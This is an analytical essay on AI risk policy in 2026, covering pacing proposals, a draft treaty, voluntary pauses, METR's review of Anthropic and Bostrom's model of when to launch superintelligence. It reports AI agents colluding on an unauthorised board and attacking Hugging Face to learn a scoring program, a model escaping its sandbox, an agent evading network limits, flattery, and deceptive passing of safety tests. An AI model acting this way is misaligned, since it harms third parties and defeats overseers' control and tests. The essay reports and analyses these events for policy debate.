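Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argues in *The Adolescence of Technology* that language models learn a wide range of humanlike motives from human writing, rather than pursuing one narrow goal, and that later training selects among these motives. He takes the risk of misalignment seriously, but thinks the case for inevitable power-seeking rests on hidden assumptions. That makes near-certainty about power-seeking hard to defend, although models could still learn it from the many characters in human writing who want power.

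In *Humanity in the Age of AI*, El Louadi (2025) doubts that the danger is real. He points out that models flatter users even when the users are wrong, and takes this as a sign that they defer to people too much. But flattery is also a small example of the second premise. Developers who wanted honest, helpful answers rewarded the answers people liked, so they got systems that tell people what they want to hear.

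The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is a more serious example. OpenAI was running about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents in a cybersecurity evaluation. METR found that the agents exchanged messages on an unauthorised board and that about 700 joined the attack, apparently mainly to learn how the evaluation's scoring program worked. Later that month, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had breached three organisations during misconfigured evaluations.

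The OpenAI agents' interest in the scoring program fits the idea in *AI 2027* that systems learn to value whatever earns high scores. It doesn't show that they had a lasting goal of their own, let alone that a superintelligence would. The attack also bears on the third premise. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei argues that well-built AI will be one of the best defences against carelessly built AI. That defence needs systems that won't join the attackers, and more than half of these agents joined them.

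### Practising on weaker systems

OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* answered the fourth premise in 2023, before the book appeared. It argued that companies should release weaker systems and learn from them, so that less depends on getting things right the first time. The incidents of 2026 partly support this argument. Nobody died, investigators worked out much of what had happened, and both companies changed how they trained and tested models.

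Companies can repair a weak AI system's faults because the system can't stop them, but they may not be able to repair a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares compare building one to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't reach after launch. Testing on the ground still makes a launch more likely to succeed, so their argument depends on the stronger claim that a superintelligence would fail in ways that practice on weaker systems doesn't reveal. Nobody can test that claim directly without building a superintelligence.

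Companies also hope to use AI for alignment research. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that an AI able to solve alignment might already be dangerous, and that people would struggle to check its solution. Their objection is weaker for work that people can check, such as finding bugs or designing tests, than for judging whether a new system's aims are good, which matters most.

Amodei thinks the right choices can make the risks "very small". The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards solve most of the problems with today's systems, but that doesn't settle who is right about later ones.

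### A treaty against superintelligence

In November 2025 researchers at MIRI published a draft international agreement that the United States and China would lead. Its main provisions are:

- **Training.** Nobody could train a model with more than 10^24 computing operations, less than a tenth of what outside analysts think GPT-4 used. Developers would have to declare runs above 10^22. People could keep using existing models that are safe.
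- **Chips.** Anyone with more computing power than 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips would have to keep it at a registered site, where inspectors could check its use. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory.
- **Research.** Governments would ban research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify.
- **Enforcement.** Members would share intelligence and could punish violations with sanctions. As a last resort they could use sabotage or military force, even against countries that hadn't signed.

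The agreement's restrictions would last until people could develop more powerful AI safely, which Yudkowsky and Soares don't expect soon. They suggest that people with artificially enhanced intelligence might eventually work out how to do this.

The research ban is necessary because better algorithms would let developers train more capable models within a fixed compute limit. If software efficiency kept tripling every year, a model that takes 10^26 operations to train today would fit under the limit in a little over four years. Banning research is harder than counting chips, because people can do research on paper. Small clusters are also easy to hide, since 16 H100s fit into two servers.

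Unlike the proposal for deterrence by sabotage, the agreement sets a limit that inspectors could measure. It would still give members a reason to bomb a country that refused to sign, so it could start a war over a data centre that might have been harmless. The researchers think the agreement would be enough to prevent superintelligence if countries adopted it now, but they admit that the political will doesn't exist. A long halt would also deprive people of any cures that a superintelligence could find, a loss that Bostrom tries to weigh in his 2026 paper.

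Some of these ideas once had support inside the industry. OpenAI's *Governance of superintelligence* (2023) proposed an international authority, like the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could inspect the largest projects. It also suggested that developers might agree to limit how much capability grows each year.

### The case for slowing down

Amodei took up the idea of limiting the pace of development in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), which takes its title from *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter that employees of leading AI companies published in July. By "pacing" he means continuing to train models, but giving developers enough time to make each one safe and outside evaluators enough time to confirm that it is.

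Two things had changed his mind. AI was speeding up the development of its successors, and the Hugging Face attack showed what a swarm of misaligned agents could do. He worried that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over the internet with a persistent network of hacked computers. His plan has three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each leading company gives outside experts roughly the access that employees have, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
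2. **Coordination among democracies.** Companies agree on common safety standards and on limits to unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. **Global coordination.** The United States and its allies seek agreements with authoritarian governments, as far as they can verify them.

Amodei committed Anthropic only to the first step. He thinks that an extra year or two before models reach critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. When others called for a pause in 2023, he thought they had nothing useful to do with the time, because studying the alignment of the weak models of that time was like studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He considers present models far more informative.

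### What a slower pace has to achieve

Halting or slowing development helps only if people use the extra time well, and how much it helps depends on how quickly research reduces the danger. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance of catastrophe is 40%. If each year of research halves that risk, two years lower it to 10%. If halving the risk takes ten years, the same two years lower it only to about 35%. Much of the disagreement is about which case is closer to the truth. Lifland, one of the AI 2027 forecasters, argues in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026) that making the risk very small will take many years.

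A country that slows down alone can also lose its lead. Suppose the American lead over China is seven months, as the AI Futures Project estimates. If American companies halved their pace and Chinese companies kept theirs, China would catch up after 14 months. By then the Americans would have made the progress that would have taken seven months at their old pace, so the slowdown would have gained them seven months. If they stopped completely, China would catch up after seven months, and they would also have gained seven months.

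Slowing down by a year or two therefore requires China to slow down as well. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development* explains that Amodei wants to achieve part of this by restricting chip exports and making models harder to steal or copy. Lifland would rather pause AI research at once and try very hard to negotiate a slowdown with China. American companies would resume only if that failed, and would then go as slowly as they could without losing. His plan gives China a clearer signal, but a pause that ended without a deal would use up some of the American lead.

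If a company postpones a training run but keeps buying chips and improving its algorithms, this less visible progress makes its next model a larger jump and can cancel much of the delay. In November Anthropic delayed the main training of its next model by at least six weeks. Lifland estimated that this would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, though he thought the true delay was slightly longer.

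Anthropic also adopted a 14-day waiting period, during which it won't use a newly trained frontier model to improve the capabilities of later ones. Amodei wants a law to start with 60 to 90 days. Lifland's model gives these median delays:

| Length of waiting period | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
|---|---|---|
| 14 days | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
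| 60 to 90 days | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

The estimates are very uncertain. The second row assumes that the rule starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model. A waiting period works better than one postponed training run because it adds time to every cycle, which Ord calls the generation time. But the previous model can continue doing research during the waiting period, which limits the effect.

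The mathematician Olle Häggström considers the 14 days absurdly short. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude separate the start of runaway self-improvement from dangerous capability. Even if each wait added its full 14 days, the total delay would be only 12 weeks. He compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where a slightly slower car still goes over the edge. The comparison assumes that driving more slowly doesn't help anyone see the edge, but Amodei hopes the extra time will help people see the danger.

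### Voluntary restraint in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some work after the summer's incidents. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported in August that OpenAI had paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped its sandbox, the isolated environment meant to contain it. The company paused one kind of training for two weeks and held back its largest planned run until 28 August. Anthropic halted outside cybersecurity evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks.

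In September OpenAI paused again, this time stopping the training and evaluation of its most capable models. According to the Press Trust of India, an agent had got around network restrictions during a training run and contacted an outside chatbot. These pauses show that companies will give up some speed after a visible failure, but not that a company would stop when a rival was ahead and nothing had gone wrong.

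Amodei's essay won quick support from Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk of xAI and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Altman promised to admit embedded evaluators too. But according to Alberto, in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Trump rejected a slowdown and China's *Global Times* called the proposal an attempt to preserve American dominance.

On 29 September Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Business Standard's *US AI accord* describes four layers of oversight:

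- technical controls, including measures to stop models from hacking systems
- an internal team that checks whether the controls work
- an independent outside auditor
- a committee of the board that receives the reports and makes sure somebody fixes the problems

The accord is voluntary and specifies no common auditor or testing method. Its layers concern how carefully companies work and do not address how fast they move. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as an instruction to press ahead, be optimistic and "police yourselves".

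### Anthropic speeds up

METR examined Anthropic's internal data between 12 August and 29 October, separately from the embedded evaluators Amodei had promised. It concluded that Anthropic's models were improving at well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) gives METR's plausible range as 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributes about 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI but is very unsure of that share. It is confident that faster growth in computing power isn't the cause.

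Public benchmark scores had seemed to rise steadily since 2024. Mowshowitz points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the acceleration is clear only if one includes models that Anthropic hasn't released. Outsiders who judge the pace by public models may therefore notice a change months late.

The finding weakens El Louadi's claim, made a year earlier, that AI progress showed no sign of speeding itself up. His narrower point still holds that no AI improves itself without people, because Anthropic's staff told METR that they mostly use AI as an assistant. METR also warns that the earlier period may have been unusually slow. It sees no major obstacle to further progress over the next 12 months, but has little confidence in that conclusion.

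Anthropic publicly favours a slower pace of development but has sped up its own. This didn't break a promise, since Amodei had committed the company only to letting evaluators in. According to Mowshowitz, Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, thinks Anthropic has already crossed the "dramatic acceleration" threshold in its own safety policy.

The assessment also showed that a company can limit what an outside evaluator publishes. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish replied that publishing the causes of the speed-up could show rivals how to go faster (statement reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, 2026). His concern is reasonable, but removing the evidence leaves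 the public relying on METR's judgement. Evaluators could avoid some of this conflict by reporting the evidence confidentially to a regulator.

### The proposals of November 2026

Six METR researchers have worked inside Anthropic since mid-October, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic rallenta lo sviluppo dei modelli e chiede una legge*. On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei announced the waiting period and the delayed training run. The company said the delay did not follow a safety incident, which makes it a better example of voluntary restraint than the summer's pauses.

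The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* reports that the delay helped Anthropic find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security, and that more than 100 other employees were following. This work is useful, especially against theft, but progress on security is much easier to count than progress on alignment.

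Amodei no longer wants to rely on voluntary measures. He proposes a federal law that would require risk assessments, independent testing and embedded evaluators, impose the waiting period, and let the government block the training or use of models that are too dangerous. Lifland supports most of this but would also limit how much computing power companies can use for AI research. Regulators could measure that use more easily than they could judge whether a model is safe.

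Hours later OpenAI published *People must remain in control of the future*, which proposes limits on how far superintelligence may exceed human intelligence. The limits would rise as safety techniques improved and people became more capable. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards. At the first threshold, these would concern people's continued ability to monitor the model. OpenAI adds that even a perfectly aligned AI could be beyond human control if people couldn't understand it.

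OpenAI wants to define the thresholds partly by *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts the next word of a text. Diario TI's *OpenAI propone limitar cuánto puede superar la IA a las personas* reports that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and misses gains from step-by-step reasoning, and that outsiders can't check OpenAI's figures because they come from its internal code. OpenAI also doesn't specify where the first limit should be, who would verify compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. In 2023 it wanted an international inspectorate, but its new essay gives governments no specific role.

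A law would settle some of these questions, and the new Democratic majority in Congress may make one more likely, according to Punto Informatico. Trump could still veto it. He rejected a slowdown in September on the grounds that "whoever wins AI wins".

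## Bostrom's 2026 model of when to launch

In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) tries to calculate how long it would be worth delaying the launch of superintelligence. In most of the cases he considers, the best delay is a few years or less, even if the launch could well kill everyone.

Bostrom compares AI development to a dangerous heart operation. He prefers this to the Russian roulette comparison that opponents sometimes use, because refusing to play roulette is safe, while a patient who refuses surgery may die of the disease. About 170,000 people die every day, and without a radical change in medicine everyone now alive will eventually die too. Yudkowsky and Soares argue that everyone will die if anyone builds a superintelligence, and Bostrom replies that this is also true if it is never built.

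Bostrom uses a *person-affecting* standard, which counts only the interests of people who exist now, so the loss of all future generations doesn't matter in itself. He also leaves out what he calls "arcane" considerations, such as aliens, simulated worlds and the moral status of digital minds. He thinks these matter too, and he had planned to cover future generations, but the paper was already too long. He warns that the results don't support any particular policy by themselves.

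### Launch now or never

Suppose that people have 40 years left on average. Bostrom assumes that a successful superintelligence would permanently give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, about 0.07% a year. The average person would then live for roughly another 1,400 years. If a launch has a probability *x* of killing everyone at once, it raises life expectancy whenever

*(1 − x) × 1,400 > 40*

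This holds for any *x* below 97%. Nearly all the benefit comes from ending ageing. If superintelligence raised remaining life expectancy only to 60 years, the limit on *x* would be 33%, or 67% if life also became twice as good.

The result means only that launching at any risk below 97% is better than never launching. A 97% risk would still be a terrible bet, and waiting for better odds may be better than either option.

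The calculation also assumes a failed launch means a quick death. In the forum discussion of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, a reader called cousin_it objected that some failures could be worse, for example if the people who controlled the AI kept everyone else in permanent servitude. If one failure in ten left people alive for 1,400 years, with each year as bad as an ordinary year is good, the tolerable risk would fall to 88%. If every failure ended that way, it would fall to 49%.

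### How long to wait

Waiting makes sense if safety research can lower the risk. Bostrom's second model has four quantities:

- ***m0*** is the annual death rate before launch, 1/40 or 0.025.
- ***m1*** is the annual death rate after a successful launch, 1/1,400 or about 0.0007.
- ***p*** is the chance that a launch today would kill everyone.
- ***s*** is the continuous rate at which research reduces *p*. An *s* of 0.105 removes 10% of the remaining risk each year, and an *s* of 2.3 removes 90%.

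People should wait as long as a little more delay gains them more than it costs. Research lowers the risk at a rate of *s × p* a year, and a successful launch is worth 1/*m1* years of life, so delay gains *s × p / m1* years per person. People also live through the delay itself, which adds one year for every year of waiting. But they die at the rate *m0*, and everyone who dies before the launch loses (1 − *p*)/*m1* expected years. The best moment to launch comes when gain and loss are equal:

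*s × p / m1 + 1 = m0 × (1 − p) / m1*

Solving for *p* gives the risk at which to launch:

*p = (m0 − m1) / (m0 + s)*

In his appendix, Bostrom derives the same rule by maximizing total expected life-years. If research makes no progress, *s* is 0 and the rule gives the 97% limit again. The table applies the rule to a starting risk of 50%.

| *s* | Share of the risk that research removes each year | Launch once the risk is at or below | Wait |
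|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 1% | 69% | None |
| 0.105 | 10% | 19% | 9.4 years |
| 0.69 | 50% | 3.4% | 3.9 years |
| 2.3 | 90% | 1.0% | 1.7 years |

Very slow progress shortens the wait because delay adds so little safety. In the top row, a year of research lowers the risk from 50% to 49.5%, which adds an average of 7 years of life per person, plus the year itself. But 2.5% of people die during that year, and each loses a one-in-two chance of 1,400 years, an average loss of 17.5 years across everyone. Very fast progress also shortens the wait, because there is soon little risk left to remove. In the bottom row, two years of research lower the risk from 50% to 0.5%. The longest possible wait under the rule, starting from a 50% risk, is 9.6 years, when research removes just under 8% of the risk each year.

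Waits can be much longer if the starting risk is higher. With a starting risk of 95% and progress of 1% a year, the rule gives a wait of 31 years. Bostrom's table has 14.3 years for this case, a misprint that a forum reader found by recalculating the figure.

Another reader complained that the 1,400-year lifespan was arbitrary, and that a lifespan of a million or a billion years would make immediate launch the answer in almost every case. But under the formula, even an unlimited lifespan shortens the wait in the second row only from 9.4 to 9.1 years. Once the lifespan is very long, extending it further hardly changes the best date, which depends almost entirely on people's chance of living to receive it.

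### How people value their own years

The basic model counts every year of life equally. Bostrom then makes three changes, and the next table includes them one at a time, again for a starting risk of 50%. The columns give the share of the risk that research removes each year.

| What the model includes | 1% | 10% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years of life only | No wait | 9.4 years | 1.7 years |
| Plus a 3% annual discount on later years | 29 years | 11.3 years | 1.7 years |
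| Plus a life twice as good after launch | No wait | 6.7 years | 1.5 years |
| Plus aversion to risk | 4.4 years | 8.4 years | 1.6 years |

Discounting means caring less about a year of life the further away it is. At a 3% annual discount rate, 1,400 years of life count as about 33 years, and 40 years count as about 18. A successful launch then less than doubles the value of a life, so the tolerable risk in the launch-or-never choice falls from 97% to 44%.

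A better life after launch, by contrast, favors launching earlier, since people have more reason to reach it soon. But with discounting, the wait in the middle column would stay above three and a half years no matter how good that life became, because people would still want a reasonable chance of surviving the launch.

The last change reflects that few people would stake their remaining years on a coin toss to double them. Bostrom uses a formula based on health economics studies, under which doubling a life makes it only about 1.67 times as valuable. Somebody with these preferences would take the bet only with at least a 60% chance of winning.

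Bostrom concludes that such changes shift the recommendations without overturning the basic result. The right-hand column supports him, since the wait hardly changes. But when research is slow, the recommendation ranges from launching at once to waiting 29 years, depending on how people value the distant future. In the bottom row of the middle column, the recommended launch comes after 8.4 years and would still have a 21% chance of killing everyone.

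### Reaching AGI before pausing

These versions assume that people could launch today and that safety research always advances at the same rate. Bostrom's next version separates the years before AGI exists from any pause between building it and deploying it widely. He expects safety research to speed up once researchers can examine the real system, test it under controlled conditions and use it to help them. After that the easy discoveries run out. One of his eight scenarios has this schedule:

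| Stage after AGI exists | Length | Share of the risk removed each year | Risk at the end, if it starts at 50% |
|---|---|---|---|
| First burst | 3.6 months | 70% | 35% |
| Fast progress | 1 year | 25% | 26% |
| Slower progress | 5 years | 5% | 20% |
| Very slow progress | No limit | 2% | – |

In this scenario the best pause is 3.6 months if the risk starts at 5%, 1.3 years if it starts at 50%, and 6.3 years if it starts at 80%. Each pause ends just as research slows down, because the next stage would reduce the risk too little to justify more deaths during the wait. A short pause therefore doesn't mean the launch is safe, since a risk that starts at 50% is still 26% at launch.

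Bostrom also lets people choose how soon AGI arrives. Suppose AGI is ten years away, today's risk is 50%, and research before AGI removes 5% of the risk each year. If people could have AGI immediately, their best choice in the model would be to take it and then pause for 1.3 years, which Bostrom summarises as "swift to harbor, slow to berth". The launch would come ten years earlier than if they waited for AGI and then paused for as long, but the risk at launch would be 26% instead of 16%.

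The advice depends on a burst of progress that nobody has observed. Bostrom's argument for it is reasonable, and Amodei similarly thinks that researchers learn far more from present models than they did from those of 2023. But the rates of progress in Bostrom's model are only illustrative. If research removed 5% of the remaining risk each year after AGI arrived, starting from a 50% risk, the best choice in the model without risk aversion would be to wait nearly six years and launch at a 37% risk.

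The model also assumes that a catastrophe can happen only at launch, so an AGI that developers are still studying can't hurt anyone, however long they study it. But OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test, so studying a dangerous system can itself be dangerous. If that risk were large, finishing an AGI and then pausing for a long time would be less attractive, and so would hurrying to build one.

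### Tests instead of a date

The versions described so far assume that the decision-maker knows the risk. In the most elaborate version, the decision-maker doesn't know it, and the risk when AGI first exists is equally likely to be 1%, 5%, 20%, 50%, 80%, 95% or 99%. Developers run a test each time research has removed another fifth of the risk, and the system fails with a probability equal to its current risk. At the first test, the average risk is 40%. A pass lowers that estimate to 24%, and a failure raises it to 64%.

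The best plan now depends on the test results. Developers launch early if the system keeps passing and continue their work if it keeps failing. On the schedule above, they wait an average of 1.4 years to launch a system whose risk starts at 1%, and 8.9 years for one whose risk starts at 99%. Compared with launching on the best fixed date, testing delays the average launch by 14 months and lowers the average risk at launch from 22.9% to 20.6%. In another scenario, testing brings the launch forward by two years, at a slightly higher risk.

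Safety tests are useful here only if dangerous systems fail them more often than safe ones do. They may not, because a system planning what Bostrom calls a treacherous turn, in which it behaves well until it is strong enough to defy its developers, would try to pass. If dangerous systems passed as often as safe ones, passing would not be evidence of safety, and developers who trusted the tests would launch too early.

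### Who should want an earlier launch

The best launch date depends on how long a person would otherwise live. Under the basic rule, with a 50% risk that falls by 10% a year, someone with 10 years left should wait about four months, while someone with 60 years left should wait nearly 13 years. People who are poor or miserable have less to lose and more to gain, so they should accept a higher risk than people who are comfortable.

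Some moral theories give extra weight to the interests of those who are worst off. Bostrom argues that this makes the best launch date earlier, partly because the old and the sick can't wait for a safer launch. He also points out that although poor countries have younger populations, their people have fewer years left on average.

The launch should come later if a human life is complete after about seventy years and further years add little to it. Old people would then gain little from a successful launch, while a failed one would harm the young most. Bostrom suspects that people find this view plausible because old age now brings illness and loneliness, which superintelligence might remove. He cites a study of hospital patients aged 80 or over, in which more than two thirds would give up at most a month of their remaining year for excellent health.

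The argument about the poor assumes that they would get the new treatments. One forum reader suggested that only the world's 3,000 or so billionaires might live for 1,400 years. Someone who had 40 years left without the treatment, and expected a 5% chance of getting it, could expect to live about 108 more years after a successful launch. The highest risk worth taking would be 63% for that person, compared with 97% for someone certain to get the treatment. The poor may have more to gain from a successful launch but less reason to expect that they would get the treatments.

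### If medicine improved without superintelligence

The urgency in Bostrom's model comes from today's death rates. If ordinary medicine raised remaining life expectancy from 40 to 100 years, the 9.4-year wait in the basic model would become about 17 years. Bostrom also gives a more extreme example, in which people become confident that ageing will slow by 90% within five years. They could then wait 50 years for a safer launch, and fewer people would die in that time than die in ten years at present rates.

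He also tests this in the version with a burst of safety research, assuming that death rates fall to one in 1,400 a year as soon as AGI exists. With a starting risk of 50%, the best pause grows from 1.3 to 6.3 years. If people discount the future at 1.5% instead of 3%, it grows to 14.9 years.

A forum reader objected that Bostrom treats such breakthroughs as a side case and never estimates how likely they are. The criticism is fair because the comparison with surgery assumes that no gentler treatment is on the way. Bostrom thinks large reductions in mortality would probably come slowly, since new treatments need long trials and then time to spread. He considers it more likely that systems just short of AGI would raise death rates, for example by helping people make biological weapons. If death rates doubled, the best pause starting from a 20% risk would fall from 1.3 years to less than seven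 months.

Other readers asked why he had ignored cryonics, the preservation of people at very low temperatures in the hope of reviving them later. In the forum discussion, Bostrom replied that existing methods might already preserve people well enough, but hardly anyone uses them and the social obstacles look large. He agreed that progress in cryonics or longevity medicine would lengthen the best wait before launch. He added that if AI short of superintelligence could speed up that medicine, any pause should come as late as possible.

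### Counting future generations

Bostrom's earlier work mostly used an *impersonal* standard, which also counts everyone who might ever live. In *Astronomical Waste* (2003), he argued that even very long delays in technology could be worthwhile if they lowered existential risk. In *Full speed ahead!*, an essay criticising both Bostrom and Amodei, Häggström cites a 2013 calculation in which Bostrom valued reducing existential risk by one millionth of a percentage point at more than a hundred million lives. About 62 million people die each year, so by that measure a reduction that small would justify a year's delay.

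The basic rule shows what happens when only the standard changes. Suppose that the aim is for humanity to survive, that some other disaster has a 0.1% chance each year of causing extinction, and that a successful launch ends this danger. The 0.1% then replaces the death rate of 2.5% in the formula, and *m1* becomes zero. From a starting risk of 50%, the two standards give very different answers:

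| Share of the risk removed each year | Existing people's life-years | Humanity's survival |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | Launch now, at 50% | Wait 170 years, until the risk is 9% |
| 10% | Wait 9.4 years, until it is 19% | Wait 38 years, until it is 0.9% |
| 90% | Wait 1.7 years, until it is 1% | Wait 3.1 years, until it is 0.04% |

The person-affecting standard therefore largely determines the result unless safety research is very fast. The waits in the other column depend on the assumed risk that other disasters will end humanity. If that risk were 1% a year, the wait in the middle row would fall from 38 to about 17 years.

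A weaker concern for the future also lengthens the wait. One forum reader supposed that people would give up 10% of their life expectancy for all later generations. If the risk starts at 20% and safety progress cuts it by a tenth each year, the wait grows from eight months to 11 years, and the risk at launch falls from about 19% to 6%. These people would still expect to live another thousand years.

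Most earlier models took the impersonal view, and Bostrom summarises several of them. Binder (2021) weighed the danger of launching against the other dangers that accumulate while humanity waits. In that model, it is best to launch when the proportional rate of safety improvement equals the background hazard, the same logic as in the right-hand column above. Aschenbrenner argued in 2020 that faster growth could improve humanity's long-run chances even if it raised the danger at first, because richer societies would spend more on safety.

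The economist Charles Jones (2024) considered an AI that speeds up economic growth but carries a constant risk of extinction each year people use it. How long people should run it depends heavily on how quickly extra wealth becomes less valuable to them as they get richer. If the AI also reduces mortality, people should tolerate a much larger total risk. Longer lives can therefore justify a risk that more wealth alone would not, and Bostrom's 2026 results depend on the same difference.

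### What existing people want

Critics also dispute whether the model represents the preferences of the people it counts. Jan Kulveit, who co-wrote *Gradual Disempowerment*, pointed out in the forum discussion that people want more than long and pleasant lives. They may want their children to be happy, the world not to end, or to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom replied that love for children and grandchildren favours delay but love for parents and grandparents favours speed, so the two roughly cancel out. His reply leaves out people who don't exist yet. A childless 25-year-old who hopes for a family has reason to care about that family, and many people want humanity to continue for its own sake.

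Another reader, habryka, compared the standard to the outlook of a sociopath who would risk everyone else's life to extend his own. He added that earlier generations could have used the same argument to gamble humanity on a slim chance of immortality. Bostrom answered that he doesn't endorse the person-affecting view all things considered. He regards it as one theory in a "moral parliament", where several theories each get some weight, and thinks it useful to work out what each implies. He also thinks governments come closer to serving existing citizens than to weighing all possible future people equally. Habryka agreed that governments favour the living, but thought this was very different from being indifferent to extinction.

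Some evidence supports Bostrom's side. A reader defending him cited falling birth rates and a study by Schubert and colleagues, in which people asked a simple, unqualified question did not rate human extinction as uniquely bad. But people can give little weight to the distant future and still refuse a gamble this large.

A thought experiment from the same discussion shows how the two standards differ. Bostrom notes that his catastrophe probability could also stand for the share of people who die. In the simplest model, a 97% chance that everyone dies is then no worse than the certain death of 97% of people, chosen at random, while the rest live for 1,400 years. Most people would find the second option monstrous, but anyone who cares about later generations should think the first is even worse, because it would probably leave no survivors to have descendants.

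Bostrom replied that the simple model was meant only to show the effect on life expectancy, and that killing people by lottery may differ morally from allowing a risky technology. He also pointed out that the lottery would create extreme inequality between winners and losers. These are good reasons not to treat the two deals as equivalent, but his formulas don't include them.

Häggström accuses Bostrom of a motte-and-bailey tactic, which means advancing a bold claim and retreating to a modest one under criticism. He argues that Bostrom can encourage people to hurry and then say that he only explored one assumption. The charge has some basis, because Bostrom concludes without qualification that surgery is the "appropriate" comparison. But Bostrom also repeatedly states the limits of his analysis and declines to recommend a policy. When Kulveit predicted that people would quote the paper without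 its caveats, Bostrom called this plausible and said he had no particular talent for keeping to a message.

Häggström also complains that Bostrom never mentions consent. A patient chooses whether to have surgery, but a superintelligence would put everyone at risk, including people who had refused. Häggström thinks that requiring everyone's agreement would amount to a ban, so he asks for a solid majority of the world's population. He suspects that most people, if offered a life of 1,000 years, would reject even a 1% risk of an AI catastrophe, but he offers no survey to support this. A majority could also vote for a delay that would deny a dying minority their only chance. When Kulveit raised a similar point, Bostrom replied that calculating the consequences can inform a decision without settling who should make it.

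### How a pause can go wrong

The model treats the launch date as something that one decision-maker can set. Bostrom knows that nobody has this control, and he lists many ways in which a real pause could do harm:

- It could come too early, achieve little and make people unwilling to pause again when it would help.
- Research could move to secret projects, to less careful countries or to armed forces with an exemption.
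- Chips and algorithms could keep improving, so that progress would be more explosive when the pause ended.
- Governments could build a system of surveillance to enforce it and then keep that system.
- A temporary ban could become permanent, and nobody would ever receive the benefits.

The basic rule gives a fixed level of risk at which to launch, so the remaining wait shrinks as research succeeds. The model itself therefore doesn't lead to the permanent delay that one reader feared, in which people told to wait three years would get the same answer a year later, and so on. Bostrom worries instead that people may dread an immediate risk so much more than a distant one that they postpone the launch every time the date arrives.

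Bostrom finds a pause most attractive when the leading developer voluntarily gives up some of its lead. Such a pause needs no new authority and ends by itself when a rival catches up. A national moratorium could last longer but brings more bureaucracy and a greater danger of military control. A worldwide ban might prevent countries from racing in secret, but if governments never lifted it, development could not continue anywhere. He sees more promise in a limited deal between the United States and China to suspend large training runs for a fixed time, perhaps with inspectors to check that the biggest data centres are idle.

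Bostrom estimates that the leading company is only a few months ahead. That might cover the first 3.6 months of rapid safety research in his schedule, but the full 1.3 years would require rivals to agree. Competition already pushes companies to follow his advice to reach AGI quickly, but it also makes his advice to pause there hard to follow. He also assumes in the model that hurrying to AGI changes neither the initial risk nor the ability to pause. But a company that hurried by skipping safety work or provoking its rivals could end up with a more dangerous system and less time to examine it.
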